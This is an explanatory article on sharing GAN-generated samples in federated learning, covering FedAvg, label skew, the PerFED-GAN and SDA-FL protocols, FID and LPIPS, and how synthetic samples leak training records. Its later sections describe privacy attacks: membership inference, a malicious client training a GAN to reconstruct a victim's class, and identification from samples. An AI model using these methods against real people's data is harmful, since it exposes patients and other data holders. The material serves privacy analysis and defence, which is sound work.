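# Privacy leakage from GAN-generated samples shared in federated learning, and its trade-off with sample fidelity

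## Federated learning, GANs and why clients share synthetic samples

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on records held by many separate parties, such as phones, hospitals or companies, while each party keeps its own records. The parties usually exchange model weights. In another form, each party trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that produces artificial records resembling real ones, and shares some of these artificial records for others to train on.

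A client is a party that holds private data and takes part in the training. The server collects what the clients send, combines it and sends the result back.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name. Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, remains the baseline for newer ones. One round goes like this:

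1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ runs ordinary gradient descent from those weights on its own $n_k$ records, usually for several passes, and arrives at new weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client sends the new weights to the server. The records stay where they are.
4. The server takes the average, weighted by how many records each client holds:

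$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of records that the participating clients hold, so a client with 600 records counts three times as much as one with 200. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$.

Each round of federated learning begins with the server sending out the same starting weights, because averaging networks that started from different weights can fail. McMahan and colleagues found that the average of two digit classifiers performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but beat both of them when they had started from the same weights.

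Clients make several passes over their data in step 2 to reduce communication. If each client instead took a single gradient step on all its records, the average would equal one step of ordinary training on the pooled data, but training would take more rounds. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with the data shuffled evenly over the clients, the single-step version needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, while FedAvg with five local passes needed 20.

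Keeping records with the client does not guarantee privacy. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that for a simple word-count model, the update reveals exactly which words a user typed. *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists later attacks that reconstruct training images from gradients. A comparison of sample sharing with weight sharing is therefore between two methods that can both leak private data.

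### What goes wrong when clients lack classes

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients when each client's records look like a random draw from the pooled data, and non-IID when the distribution differs from client to client. The severe case is label skew, where a client holds only some of the classes.

Suppose two clinics want to train a classifier that identifies malignant moles from their width alone. Clinic A holds only malignant moles, all of width 2. Clinic B holds the same number of moles, all benign and of width 1. The model is a logistic regression that gives the probability of malignancy as $\sigma(wx+b)$, where $x$ is the width and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both $w$ and $b$ start at zero. Each clinic takes ten gradient steps of size 1 on its own data, and the server averages the resulting weights.

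| Model | Probability of malignancy, width 2 (truly malignant) | Probability of malignancy, width 1 (truly benign) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A after ten local steps | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Clinic B after ten local steps | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Average of the two | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Ten steps on the pooled records | 0.70 | 0.49 |

Clinic A's model classifies nearly every mole as malignant because A's records contain no benign ones. Clinic B has only benign moles, and its model makes the opposite error. Averaging the two models gives one that classifies every mole as benign, whereas ten training steps on the pooled records give a model that classifies both kinds correctly, with predictions only just on the right side of one half. Each clinic's later training steps moved its model in a direction that the other clinic's records would have corrected, a problem known as client drift.

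*Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels* (Yu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) studies the extreme case, in which each client holds one class and cannot see the part of the model that represents the others. Its classifiers place records and classes as points in a shared space, and training normally pulls each record towards its own class and pushes it away from the rest. Without the push, the loss is lowest when all the points coincide, which leaves the classifier unable to tell the classes apart.

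The effect of uneven data across clients depends on the task. On MNIST, McMahan and colleagues gave most clients only two digits each. FedAvg still reached 99% accuracy, but took 229 rounds instead of the 20 it needed on evenly shuffled data. They interpreted this as robustness to uneven data. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) found larger losses on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, using ten clients. Central training reached 81.51% accuracy, and FedAvg on evenly shuffled data reached 80.83%. FedAvg fell to 67.00% with two classes per client and 43.85% with one.

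Zhao and colleagues tied the loss to a simple quantity, the gap between a client's class shares and those of the whole population:

$$\sum_{i} \left| p^{(k)}(y=i) - p(y=i) \right|$$

With ten equally common classes, the distance between a client's class mix and the overall mix runs from 0 for a balanced client to 1.8 for a client with one class. Accuracy barely changes over most of that range, then falls sharply near the top. It was about 69% at 1.62, where a client's main class makes up roughly 91% of its records, about 54% at 1.764, where that share is roughly 98%, and about 44% at 1.8. A client that gets even a small number of records from the classes it lacks therefore recovers a large part of the loss, which is the best reason to think that sharing samples might help.

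Better averaging rules have not removed the accuracy loss that occurs when clients hold different classes. Aiersilan (2026), in *Benchmarking Federated Learning and Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification*, sorted a set of 3D shapes by class and gave each of five clients one consecutive slice. Central training reached 92.26% accuracy, FedAvg 58.51%, and the best of thirteen federated algorithms 76.32%. That algorithm ranked in the middle on a second dataset, of patients' head shapes. The split is a deliberate worst case, and real clinics' data usually overlap more.

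### How a GAN learns from records

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random noise $z$ into a synthetic sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a record, real or synthetic, and outputs the probability that it is real. Both networks play for the same quantity, which $D$'s training raises and $G$'s training lowers:

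$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is large when $D$ gives real records a high probability, and the second is large when $D$ gives synthetic records a low probability. Training alternates between the two networks: the discriminator takes one or more gradient steps on a batch of real records and a batch of synthetic ones, then the generator takes one step.

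For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of the generator's samples. Substituting it back shows that the game has its optimum where $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$ and the discriminator outputs one half for every input. This result assumes networks of unlimited capacity. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual convergence conditions fail for real networks and that practitioners rely on training tricks. A common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample and misses the variety of the data.

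Real records $x$ appear only in the first term of the objective, and that term does not contain $G$. The generator's update uses the second term alone:

$$\nabla_{\theta_g} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\left(1 - D(G(z^{(i)}))\right)$$

The generator receives the slope of $D$ at a synthetic sample, which indicates how to change each pixel so that $D$ would rate the image as more real. The records affect the generator only through $D$'s weights. Goodfellow and colleagues counted this as a possible statistical advantage, since parts of the input are never copied directly into the generator's parameters. It also makes the discriminator's updates a natural place to apply differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a client releases.

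Training the generator only through the discriminator does not by itself protect a client's records. The client has a finite set of records, not access to $p_{\text{data}}$, and a generator that matched that set perfectly would reproduce those records. A discriminator that has learned to recognise individual records can steer the generator towards them.

A plain GAN gives no control over the class of the images it generates. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fixed this by feeding the label $y$ to both networks, so that the terms of the training objective become $\log D(x|y)$ and $\log(1 - D(G(z|y)))$. The discriminator checks whether an image is a convincing example of its stated class, so the generator has to produce one. Trained on MNIST, their network generated the digit given by the label. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field,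 describes a later variant in which the discriminator has a second output that predicts the class, and both networks are trained to make that prediction correct.

In federated learning, a conditional generator is useful because it produces each sample with a label, which the receiver needs to train a classifier. It also lets the sender choose how many samples of each class to make. A client that holds only one class does not need conditioning, because all its samples have the same label.

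### Two measures of likeness

Fidelity is how closely synthetic samples resemble the real data. For images the standard measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They passed all the real training images through Inception-v3, an image classifier trained beforehand on other data, and recorded the activations of its last pooling layer as a list of features per image. They did the same with 50,000 generated images. Each set then boils down to a mean vector and a covariance matrix, $(m_w, C_w)$ for the real images and $(m, C)$ for the generated ones, and the distance between them is

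$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID is the squared distance between the average features of the two sets, plus a term that grows as the spread of the features and their correlations differ. With a single feature, this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Lower is better, and zero means the two sets have the same mean and covariance. When Heusel and colleagues damaged real images step by step, for instance with noise, blur or black rectangles, FID rose with each step.

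Two properties of FID matter for privacy. First, it compares generated samples with the training set, so a generator that replayed its training records would score close to zero, and FID does not distinguish it from an excellent generator. Second, FID is unreliable when computed on the share of a client with a few hundred records, which are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix over about two thousand features.

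LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) answers a different question: how alike do these two particular images look? Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built it because pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide. Blurring a photograph changes its look a great deal and its pixel values only a little. LPIPS runs both images through a network, scales the activations at each position to unit length, and compares them layer by layer:

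$$\text{LPIPS}(a, b) = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{p=1}^{N_l} \left\lVert w_l \odot (\hat{a}^l_p - \hat{b}^l_p) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{a}^l_p$ and $\hat{b}^l_p$ are the scaled activations of images $a$ and $b$ at position $p$ of layer $l$, which has $N_l$ positions, and the weights $w_l$ set how much each channel counts. Zhang and colleagues fitted those weights to human judgments of which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. On their tests, pixel distance agreed with people 63.2% of the time and off-the-shelf networks did so between 67% and 69% of the time, while people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time.

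FID compares two distributions, while LPIPS compares two images. A set of a thousand varied samples can have a good FID even if one of them is a copy of a patient's scan. Finding that copy requires comparing each sample with each real record.

### Sending samples instead of records

To address missing classes, Zhao and colleagues gave ten clients that each held only one class a common set of 4,000 real images covering all classes. The set was a tenth the size of the clients' combined data, and accuracy rose from about 44% to 74.12%. This approach requires a suitable dataset and permission to share it, and hospitals often have neither. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) describes GAN samples as an increasingly popular substitute where privacy law restricts direct sharing. It also lists mode collapse and vulnerability to membership inference, an attack that infers whether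 a given record was in the training data, among the common limits of GANs.

A client can train a generator on its own records and share samples from it, so that other clients can learn from classes they lack. In the mole example, suppose clinic B receives synthetic malignant moles of width 2, as many as it has benign ones, and clinic A receives the same number of synthetic benign moles of width 1. If the samples are this accurate, each clinic's ten local steps are identical to the ten pooled steps, so averaging the two models changes nothing and the drift disappears.

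In 2020, Yu and colleagues considered using a GAN to supply the missing classes but decided against it because it would be a separate, resource-intensive process. Researchers have since become more willing to use those resources. *FederatedFactory* (Moleri, Internò and colleagues, 2026) has clients exchange whole generative modules in a single round, and on medical images it matches central training even when no two clients share a class.

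In *WHERE to Generate Matters* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2026), FedAvg reached 55.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 split unevenly over 20 clients. Adding synthetic images until each client's classes were equally large raised accuracy to 79.91%, but took 226,783 images. Adding only 13,437 images, in the classes each client was short of, gave 71.65%. These figures overstate the gain from a real exchange, because the generator had trained on the full dataset, which no client in a federation has. The generator was also a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many small steps, whereas the exchanges discussed here use GANs.

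The client makes the samples from its private records, so they may reveal facts about those records to whoever receives them. Samples that preserve more of what is in the records are more useful to the receivers, but Shao and colleagues warn that they may also reveal more.

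## How a sample exchange works and who sees the samples

What receivers can learn about a client's records from a synthetic sample exchange depends on what the client sends, how often, and to whom. In PerFED-GAN (2022), clients exchange fresh samples every round and never share weights, while in SDA-FL (2022), they send samples once and then exchange weights every round, as in FedAvg.

### PerFED-GAN: new samples every round and no weights

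FedAvg can only average networks of the same shape. That is a problem when the clients are companies that have each designed their own classifier and want to keep the design secret. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PerFED-GAN*, let every client keep its own network and exchange nothing but labelled synthetic samples:

1. Each client trains its classifier on its own records.
2. The client uses this classifier as the discriminator of a GAN and trains a generator against it, again on its own records.
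3. The client draws samples from the generator and uploads them with their labels.
4. The server sorts all the uploads by class into one pool and sends each client a random selection from it.
5. The client adds the selection to its own records and retrains its classifier.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat for a set number of rounds.

The idea comes from co-training, an older method in which two classifiers label examples for each other. A synthetic image that one client made as a "horse" serves the others as an image that this client has labelled as a horse. Co-training works best when the classifiers differ, and Cao and colleagues derived a bound that expresses this for two classes. Suppose one client, the teacher, has a classifier with an error rate of at most $a$. Another client, the student, has an error rate of at most $b$ and receives $\beta$ of the teacher's samples for each record of its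 own. Given enough records and samples, the bound on the student's error rate after retraining is

$$b' = \max\{\, b + \beta\,(a - d),\; 0 \,\}$$

where $d$ is the share of inputs on which the teacher and the retrained student disagree. The bound improves only if $d$ is larger than $a$. With $a = b = 0.30$, $d = 0.33$ and $\beta = 5$, it falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Clients with different data tend to have classifiers that disagree more, so they have more to gain. The gain shrinks over the rounds as the classifiers become alike. The derivation counts a wrong label as the only possible flaw in a synthetic sample, so it does not cover samples that are blurred or nearly identical.

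Repeating the steps also affects privacy, because from the second round on, a client's discriminator is a classifier that has already trained on other clients' samples. Traces of one client's records could therefore reach the server again in samples that another client made.

In the main experiment, 100 clients each held 500 images from CIFAR-10 and a small network of randomly chosen shape. Each client received five synthetic samples per local image, or 2,500 in all. Cao and colleagues reported gains in accuracy relative to what each client achieved by training alone, so an improvement from 60% to 80% is a 33% gain. With evenly shuffled data, the average gain was 17.2%, and individual clients gained between 8% and 33%. In the non-IID version, each client drew 450 of its images from six classes and only 50 from the other four. The average gain was 35%, with a range of 14% to 67%. On CIFAR-100,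 which has a hundred classes and so fewer images of each, the average gain was 24% with evenly shuffled data and 49% with non-IID data.

These percentages are relative gains over a classifier trained on only 500 images, so a 35% gain would lift accuracy from, say, 40% to 54%. In the non-IID version, each client's test images also had the same class mix as its training images, so the test gave little weight to the classes the client lacked. On evenly shuffled CIFAR-100 images, PerFED-GAN did worse than one weight-sharing method, FedAvg followed by some training on each client's own data. On the non-IID split, it beat the best weight-sharing method by 12%.

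Sending more samples soon brings little further improvement. When Cao and colleagues raised the number of synthetic samples per local image from 8 to 32, traffic quadrupled but performance rose by only 2%. They also tried shortening GAN training to make the samples less revealing.

### SDA-FL: one upload of samples, then weights every round

*Federated Learning with GAN-based Data Synthesis for Non-IID Clients* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2022) describes SDA-FL, or synthetic data aided federated learning. The method keeps FedAvg and adds a single upload of samples before FedAvg starts.

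1. Each client trains a GAN on its own records and uploads 4,000 samples without labels. The server pools them.
2. At the start of each round, every client downloads the current global model and the latest labels for the pool.
3. The client trains on a blend of its own records and the synthetic samples, and sends its new weights to the server.
4. The server runs each client's new model on the samples that came from that client. If the model gives one class a probability above 0.95, the sample gets that class as its label. Otherwise it has no label for now.
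5. The server averages the weights and then trains the averaged model for a few steps on the labelled synthetic samples.

A label that a model predicts in this way is called a pseudo-label. The server labels each client's samples with that client's own model because the model and the generator were trained on the same records. A model from a client with no records of a class could hardly recognise it. The predictions improve as the models do, so the server repeats step 4 every round. This adds almost no traffic, because only the labels have to be sent after the first upload.

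The blending in step 3 happens at the level of single images. The client draws a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and combines a synthetic image $\hat{x}$ with a real one $x$:

$$\bar{x} = \lambda \hat{x} + (1-\lambda)\, x$$

The training loss weights the two labels in the same proportion as the images. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.3 and a synthetic image of a dog is blended with a real image of a cat, the classifier is trained to predict 30% dog and 70% cat. The client also trains on its unblended real images because the pseudo-labels are unreliable in the early rounds.

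Li and colleagues chose an unconditional GAN so that the method would also work for clients with unlabelled records. They compared it with a class-conditional GAN on CIFAR-10, with two classes per client. The unconditional GAN's samples had better fidelity, with an FID of 114.56 against 154.27, but the final classifier's accuracy was less than one percentage point higher, at 67.89% against 67.22%.

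The main experiments used ten clients and 200 rounds. On CIFAR-10, each client held 5,000 real images and uploaded nearly as many synthetic ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | One class per client: FedAvg / SDA-FL | Two classes: FedAvg / SDA-FL | Three classes: FedAvg / SDA-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 83.44 / 98.19 | 97.61 / 98.26 | 98.42 / 98.50 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 16.50 / 85.70 | 73.50 / 86.87 | 82.47 / 87.06 |
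| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.05 / 88.46 | 81.11 / 90.70 | 84.18 / 93.16 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.36 / 37.70 | 61.28 / 67.89 | 79.33 / 84.56 |

The samples help most when each client holds one class, and less as clients hold more. On CIFAR-10 with one class per client, SDA-FL doubled FedAvg's accuracy, but only to 38%, which is too low to be of much use. The samples were probably too poor, since photographs of animals and vehicles are much harder to generate than images of digits or clothes.

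The size of these gains also depends on the FedAvg baseline, which varies widely between papers. With one CIFAR-10 class per client, FedAvg reached 18.36% here, 43.85% in Zhao and colleagues' experiment and 11.36% in Moleri and colleagues'. Each group used its own network and training settings, so gains over FedAvg cannot be compared across these papers.

On FashionMNIST with two classes per client, a model trained only on the pooled synthetic samples reached 66.0% accuracy, while plain FedAvg, which uses no synthetic samples, reached 73.50%. The samples were valuable as a supplement to real records but a poor replacement for them. Accuracy fell by nearly 3% when the server skipped its few training steps on the samples.

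### Choices in the design and what they expose

A client that sends samples once exposes a single set, but in PerFED-GAN every client sends the server a new set each round, from a generator that has trained further on the same records. Other clients see fewer samples because they receive only a selection each round. If all 100 clients upload equally, a selection of 2,500 samples contains about 25 from each. After 100 rounds, a client has received about 2,500 samples from each of the others, five times the number of real images each client holds.

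Work from 2026 favours a single exchange, and clients often no longer train a generator. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026), each client sends only the sums of its records' features for each class, and the server generates a synthetic dataset from these sums under differential privacy. The guarantee covers a record's content but not its class label. In *Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning with Server-Side Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2026), clients send aggregated image features, and a ready-made diffusion model on the server generates the images. The paper notes a potential privacy risk in an earlier method, which required clients to upload features of individual images. Exchanging GAN samples remains simpler where no ready-made model fits the data.

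**Who trains the GAN.** In both protocols above, each client trains its own GAN. Clients can also train one GAN together, but then they have to share more than samples. In *FedGAN* (2020), clients train a generator and a discriminator locally and send the parameters of both networks to an intermediary every $K$ steps. The intermediary averages them and sends the averages back.

Hardy, Le Merrer and Sericola (2018) designed *MD-GAN* to halve the clients' computing work by putting a single generator on the server and only the discriminators on the clients. In each iteration the server sends every client two batches of synthetic images. The client trains its discriminator on one batch and some real records. For the other batch, it works out how each pixel should change to make the image look more real, and sends these corrections back. The server averages the corrections and updates the generator.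 From time to time, the clients also swap discriminators directly with one another.

A jointly trained generator learns from all clients' records, so a sample from it does not identify a particular client. However, clients expose their discriminators during training, to the intermediary in one design and to other clients in the other. Joint training also may not produce better samples. On chest X-rays split over six simulated hospitals, Li and colleagues measured 96.25% accuracy for SDA-FL, 94.57% for a method that trains one GAN jointly, and 94.05% for FedAvg. They attributed SDA-FL's advantage to its locally trained GANs, but the two GAN-based methods also use the samples differently, so the comparison does not establish that local training produces better samples.

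**What clients send.** A client that has trained a GAN can send samples, the generator or the discriminator. Samples are the safest of these in the sense that they cannot reveal more than the generator they came from. Anyone with the generator can draw the same number of samples from it and attack them just as effectively. They can also inspect the generator's weights or draw as many more samples as they like.

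Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, give the formal version. Let $V$ be the weights of a generator that a client trained on its records with a randomised procedure, and $W$ the weights it would get if one record were different. Let $Z$ be the random noise that the generator turns into samples. Then

$$D_\alpha\big(f_V(Z),\, f_W(Z)\big) \le D_\alpha(V, W)$$

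Here $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how easily an observer could tell two distributions apart. The left side applies to an observer who sees the samples, and the right side to one who sees the generator. This is the post-processing property of differential privacy: processing an output without using the records again cannot increase what it reveals about them.

The last condition is easy to break. A client that generates 10,000 images and sends the 4,000 that look most like its real records has used those records again, and its selection can reveal information that the generator does not. The pseudo-labels in SDA-FL, which come from a classifier trained on the client's records, are a milder case. The server already has that classifier, so the labels give it no new information, but they can give some to the other clients, which don't have the classifier.

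*Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for linear models, a single sample can leak as much as the whole model on some datasets if the receiver chooses the input noise. A client should therefore draw the noise itself and keep it secret, and should not offer a service that generates samples from noise that others submit.

With hidden noise, samples can leak strictly less than the generator, and the 2026 paper proved that for linear generators this can hold however many samples the client releases. When one record changes the weights only slightly, the leakage is at most about

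$$\frac{2R^2}{2R^2 + d - 1}$$

of the generator's, where $d$ is the generator's width and $R$ is the size of its weights relative to the privacy noise that the client added to them. With $d = 10$, the fraction is 0.18 for $R = 1$ and 0.96 for $R = 10$. Large weights thus remove nearly all of the benefit. The proof does not cover deep networks such as GANs. In tests on small nonlinear generators, an attack's success rose with the number of samples and then levelled off, which fits the theory.

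Samples can still leak private data, because the inequality only compares them with their generator. If the generator has memorised a patient's scan, the samples may contain it. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (Mustaquim, 2025) describes a membership inference attack that needs neither the model's internals nor any real data. The attacker queries the generator for many samples and looks for dense clusters among them, which correspond to dense regions of the training data.

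A client that sends its generator gives up this protection, but the receiver can then make as many samples as it needs. Cao and colleagues considered this option for PerFED-GAN and noted that it could add to the privacy risk. *Federated clustering with GAN-based data synthesis* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses it to sort unlabelled records into groups. Each client uploads its generator and its number of records, and the server draws that many samples from each generator and finds the group centres. On MNIST with one digit per client, the groups' agreement with the true digits scored 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.530 when all the records were in one place and 0.414 for an earlier federated method. The paper's abstract describes clients uploading synthetic data, but in its procedure they upload generators, so anyone reviewing such an exchange should check which of the two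 the clients send.

The discriminator is the worst thing to share, because it is the network that trained directly on the real records. The strongest attack in *LOGAN* (2017), an early study of membership inference against generative models, needs only the discriminator. *GAN-Leaks* (2019), which classifies such attacks by what the attacker can access, spends little time on this case because developers normally discard the discriminator after training. That assumption fails for joint training and for PerFED-GAN, whose discriminator is also the classifier the client wanted. A company that puts this classifier into a product gives its users a discriminator trained on the company's records.

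Clients can send their generators to a server or to each other. Moleri and colleagues tested both arrangements on CIFAR-10, with one class per client and a single exchange of generators. When the clients used a server, which trained a classifier on synthetic images only, accuracy was 84.30%. When they sent their generators to each other, each client could add its own real images to the synthetic ones, and the combined classifiers reached 90.57%. Training on all the real images in one place gave 94.69%. The peer arrangement needed about 19 gigabytes of traffic instead of 1.9, because every generator went to every other client.

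Moleri and colleagues recommend the peer arrangement for groups that cannot trust a central server. It removes the server but gives each client's generator to nine other parties instead of one, so it suits a group whose members trust one another more than they trust any operator. It also makes withdrawal harder. A client can leave by having the others delete its generator, but nobody can check that all nine have done so. The generators were diffusion models. Moleri and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal privacy guarantee.

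### Who can observe what

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning for Tabular Data*, divide attackers on federated learning into insiders (the server and the clients) and outsiders (eavesdroppers on the network and users of the finished model). Insiders are usually assumed to be semi-honest, which means they follow the protocol but try to learn private facts from whatever they receive. The table applies this division to the designs above. It omits eavesdroppers because they see whatever crosses the network if the clients do not encrypt their connections.

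| Design | Server | Other clients | Users of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerFED-GAN | Each client's labelled samples, every round, with the sender's identity | A random mix of everyone's samples, every round | Any client's classifier that its owner publishes |
| SDA-FL | 4,000 samples per client, once; each client's weights, every round | The pool of samples with pseudo-labels; the averaged model, every round | The global model |
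| Generators to a server | Each client's generator and number of records | The result computed from the samples, such as a classifier or group centres | The same result, if the group publishes it |
| Generators to peers | No server | Each client's generator | The clients' combined classifiers |
| Joint GAN with averaging | Each client's generator and discriminator, repeatedly | The averages of both networks | The generator, or samples from it |
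| Joint GAN with swapped discriminators | Each client's corrections to synthetic images, every iteration | Batches of synthetic images; one another's discriminators | The generator, or samples from it |

The server is the best-placed observer in most of these designs because it knows which client sent each sample. A random mix hides the sender from other clients only if there are enough of them. In an exchange between two hospitals, each knows that any sample it did not send came from the other. Even in a large group, a rare class can identify its source, for example if only one hospital treats a certain disease. Clients that share information with each other can remove their own samples from the mix and narrow down who sent the rest.

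In SDA-FL, the server receives both samples and weights from the same client and can use them together, so a review of the samples alone would miss part of the privacy risk. PerFED-GAN avoids sharing weights but exposes more through samples.

### GANs as a tool of attack

Much of the literature on GANs and leakage in federated learning concerns an attacker who trains a GAN on what other clients have shared. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes such an attack on a group that exchanges only the weights of a classifier. A malicious client downloads the shared classifier, uses it as a discriminator, and trains a generator to produce images that the classifier assigns to a class only the victim holds. It then trains on these images under a different class label. The victim's next update has to separate the real class from the imitation, which reveals finer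 detail. In one test, 40 honest clients each held pictures of one person's face, and an attacker with no data of its own reconstructed a victim's face. The result is a typical member of the class, not a copy of a record. As Wu and colleagues point out, it resembles the real data only where all members of a class look alike, such as images of the digit 3 or of one person. They adapted the attack to tables of bank customers, where it recovers the distribution of attributes such as income within a class. The leak in these attacks comes from the shared classifier, whereas in a sample exchange the owner of the records trains the GAN and sends out its samples on purpose, and the receiver needs no GAN to learn from them. SDA-FL's clients also download a shared classifier every round, so a malicious client could attempt this attack as well. PerFED-GAN's clients never receive a shared classifier.

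## How generated samples reveal training records

Memorisation is a generator's tendency to reproduce particular training records, or to generate more samples close to them than expected from the wider population.

### Why samples gather around the training records

In theory, a generator's best result is to reproduce its training set. Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, studied how training approaches this end point. They simplified the GAN by replacing the generator with a probability distribution that training adjusts directly. After training for a time $t$ on $n$ records, the distance between the model's distribution and the true population is, with high probability, at most

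$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{t}} + \frac{B\,t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on neither $t$ nor $n$. The term with $A$ shrinks as the model learns the population. The term with $B$ grows as the model also fits the accidents of the particular records. Their sum is smallest at a training time proportional to $n^{1/3}$, so by this formula a client with 500 records should stop about 4.6 times sooner than one with 50,000, and its error bound is still about 2.2 times as large. If training goes on forever, the model's distribution converges to the training records themselves.

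Real generators rarely get that far. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (2020) offers the intuition that a generator learns to turn certain noise vectors into images that match the training records and, because it is a continuous function, turns slightly different vectors into slightly different images. The paper presents this as a reason why GANs can produce new data, but the new images still tend to lie near the training records.

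A small calculation shows what this does to an individual record. Let $m$ be the share of the population that closely resembles the record. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the generator's samples are near-copies of training records, spread evenly over all $n$ of them. A sample then resembles the record with probability

$$(1-q)\,m + \frac{q}{n}$$

If the client had never held the record, the probability would be only $(1-q)\,m$. With $q = 1\%$, $n = 500$ records and a patient whom one person in a million resembles ($m = 10^{-6}$), samples that look like the patient are about 21 times as common as they would be without the patient's record. This factor drops to 1.2 if the client has 50,000 records, or to 1.02 if it has 500 records but one person in a thousand resembles the patient. At the same rate of copying, a record is therefore much easier to detect when the dataset is small and the record is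 unusual.

### What makes memorisation worse

Long training is one cause of leakage. In *This Person (Probably) Exists*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) trained StyleGAN, a widely used image generator, on photographs of faces and tested at intervals how well an attacker could work out whose faces were in the training set. The FID stopped improving after about 17,000 iterations, but the attacker's precision kept rising. Clients in PerFED-GAN retrain their generators on the same records in every round, so they can train past the point where FID stops improving without noticing.

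Mode collapse concentrates the privacy risk on patients whose records resemble the few kinds of image the generator still produces. If it can produce only ten kinds, 2,500 samples contain about 250 of each, so images close to such a patient's record appear repeatedly. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) adds that the reduced variety can look like generalisation and hide memorisation. However, collapse does not have to produce exact copies. The adversarial objective only requires the generated and real distributions to match, and Majhi and Bagchi (2026) point out in *The Null Is the Hard Part* that nothing in it forces the generator to match a record pixel for pixel.

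Some records are also more exposed than others. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reviews evidence that diffusion models replicate training images that occur several times in the data or look unlike the rest. In a hospital's data, these could be images from a patient with thirty scans or a patient with a rare deformity.

A client with few, skewed records meets most of these conditions. In PerFED-GAN's non-IID experiment, each client had only about a dozen images of each of its four scarcest classes, and a generator that has to produce convincing samples of such a class has only those images to learn from. The client's data are also the least likely to include many similar people, whose presence would make any one of them harder to identify.

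### Four things the samples can reveal

Suppose a skin clinic trains a GAN on photographs of 500 patients' moles and shares the samples.

A generated sample may be a copy or near-copy of a training record. One of the clinic's synthetic images might show a real patient's mole, slightly blurred, with the same scar beside it. The blur gives little protection. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that slightly noisy versions of a private image can also be a privacy concern.

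Membership means that a given record was in the training data. An insurer that already has a photograph of a patient's mole might notice that many of the clinic's generated samples closely resemble it and conclude that the patient went to this clinic, even though it learns nothing new about the mole. The harm depends on what being in the dataset implies about the patient, which is little for a general practice but a lot for a cancer or HIV clinic.

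The samples can reveal an identity without copying any record. A synthetic image might show a patient's skin from an angle that no training photograph has. To identify the patient, the insurer then needs only another photograph of them, which is much easier to get than the clinic's file. Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025) stress in *LCMem* that copy-detection software misses new images of the same person, while person-recognition software tends to fail on degraded images.

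Finally, the samples reveal facts about the client as a whole. If 80% of the clinic's samples show malignant moles, the clinic is probably a referral centre for cancer. *Examining the Capability of GANs to Replace Real Biomedical Images* (2019) generated synthetic medical datasets with the same size and mix of labels as the originals, so anyone can learn the holder's case mix by counting the labels in such a set. The samples may also reveal the mix of people in the training data. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), who studied perceived race in GAN images, list imbalances that a model replicates from its training data as one type of bias.

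A useful way to tell a privacy leak from the information that samples are meant to convey is to ask whether the receiver would have learned the same thing had the client held different records from the same population. A clinic's samples would still show that malignant moles tend to be wider, which is the kind of information the clinic means to share. Copies of records, membership in the training data and patients' identities are leaks because they depend on particular people having been in the data. Majhi and Bagchi base their test for memorisation on the same idea. A model that has learned only the population may produce images similar to its training data, but it has no tendency to match those images more closely than unseen ones drawn the same way.

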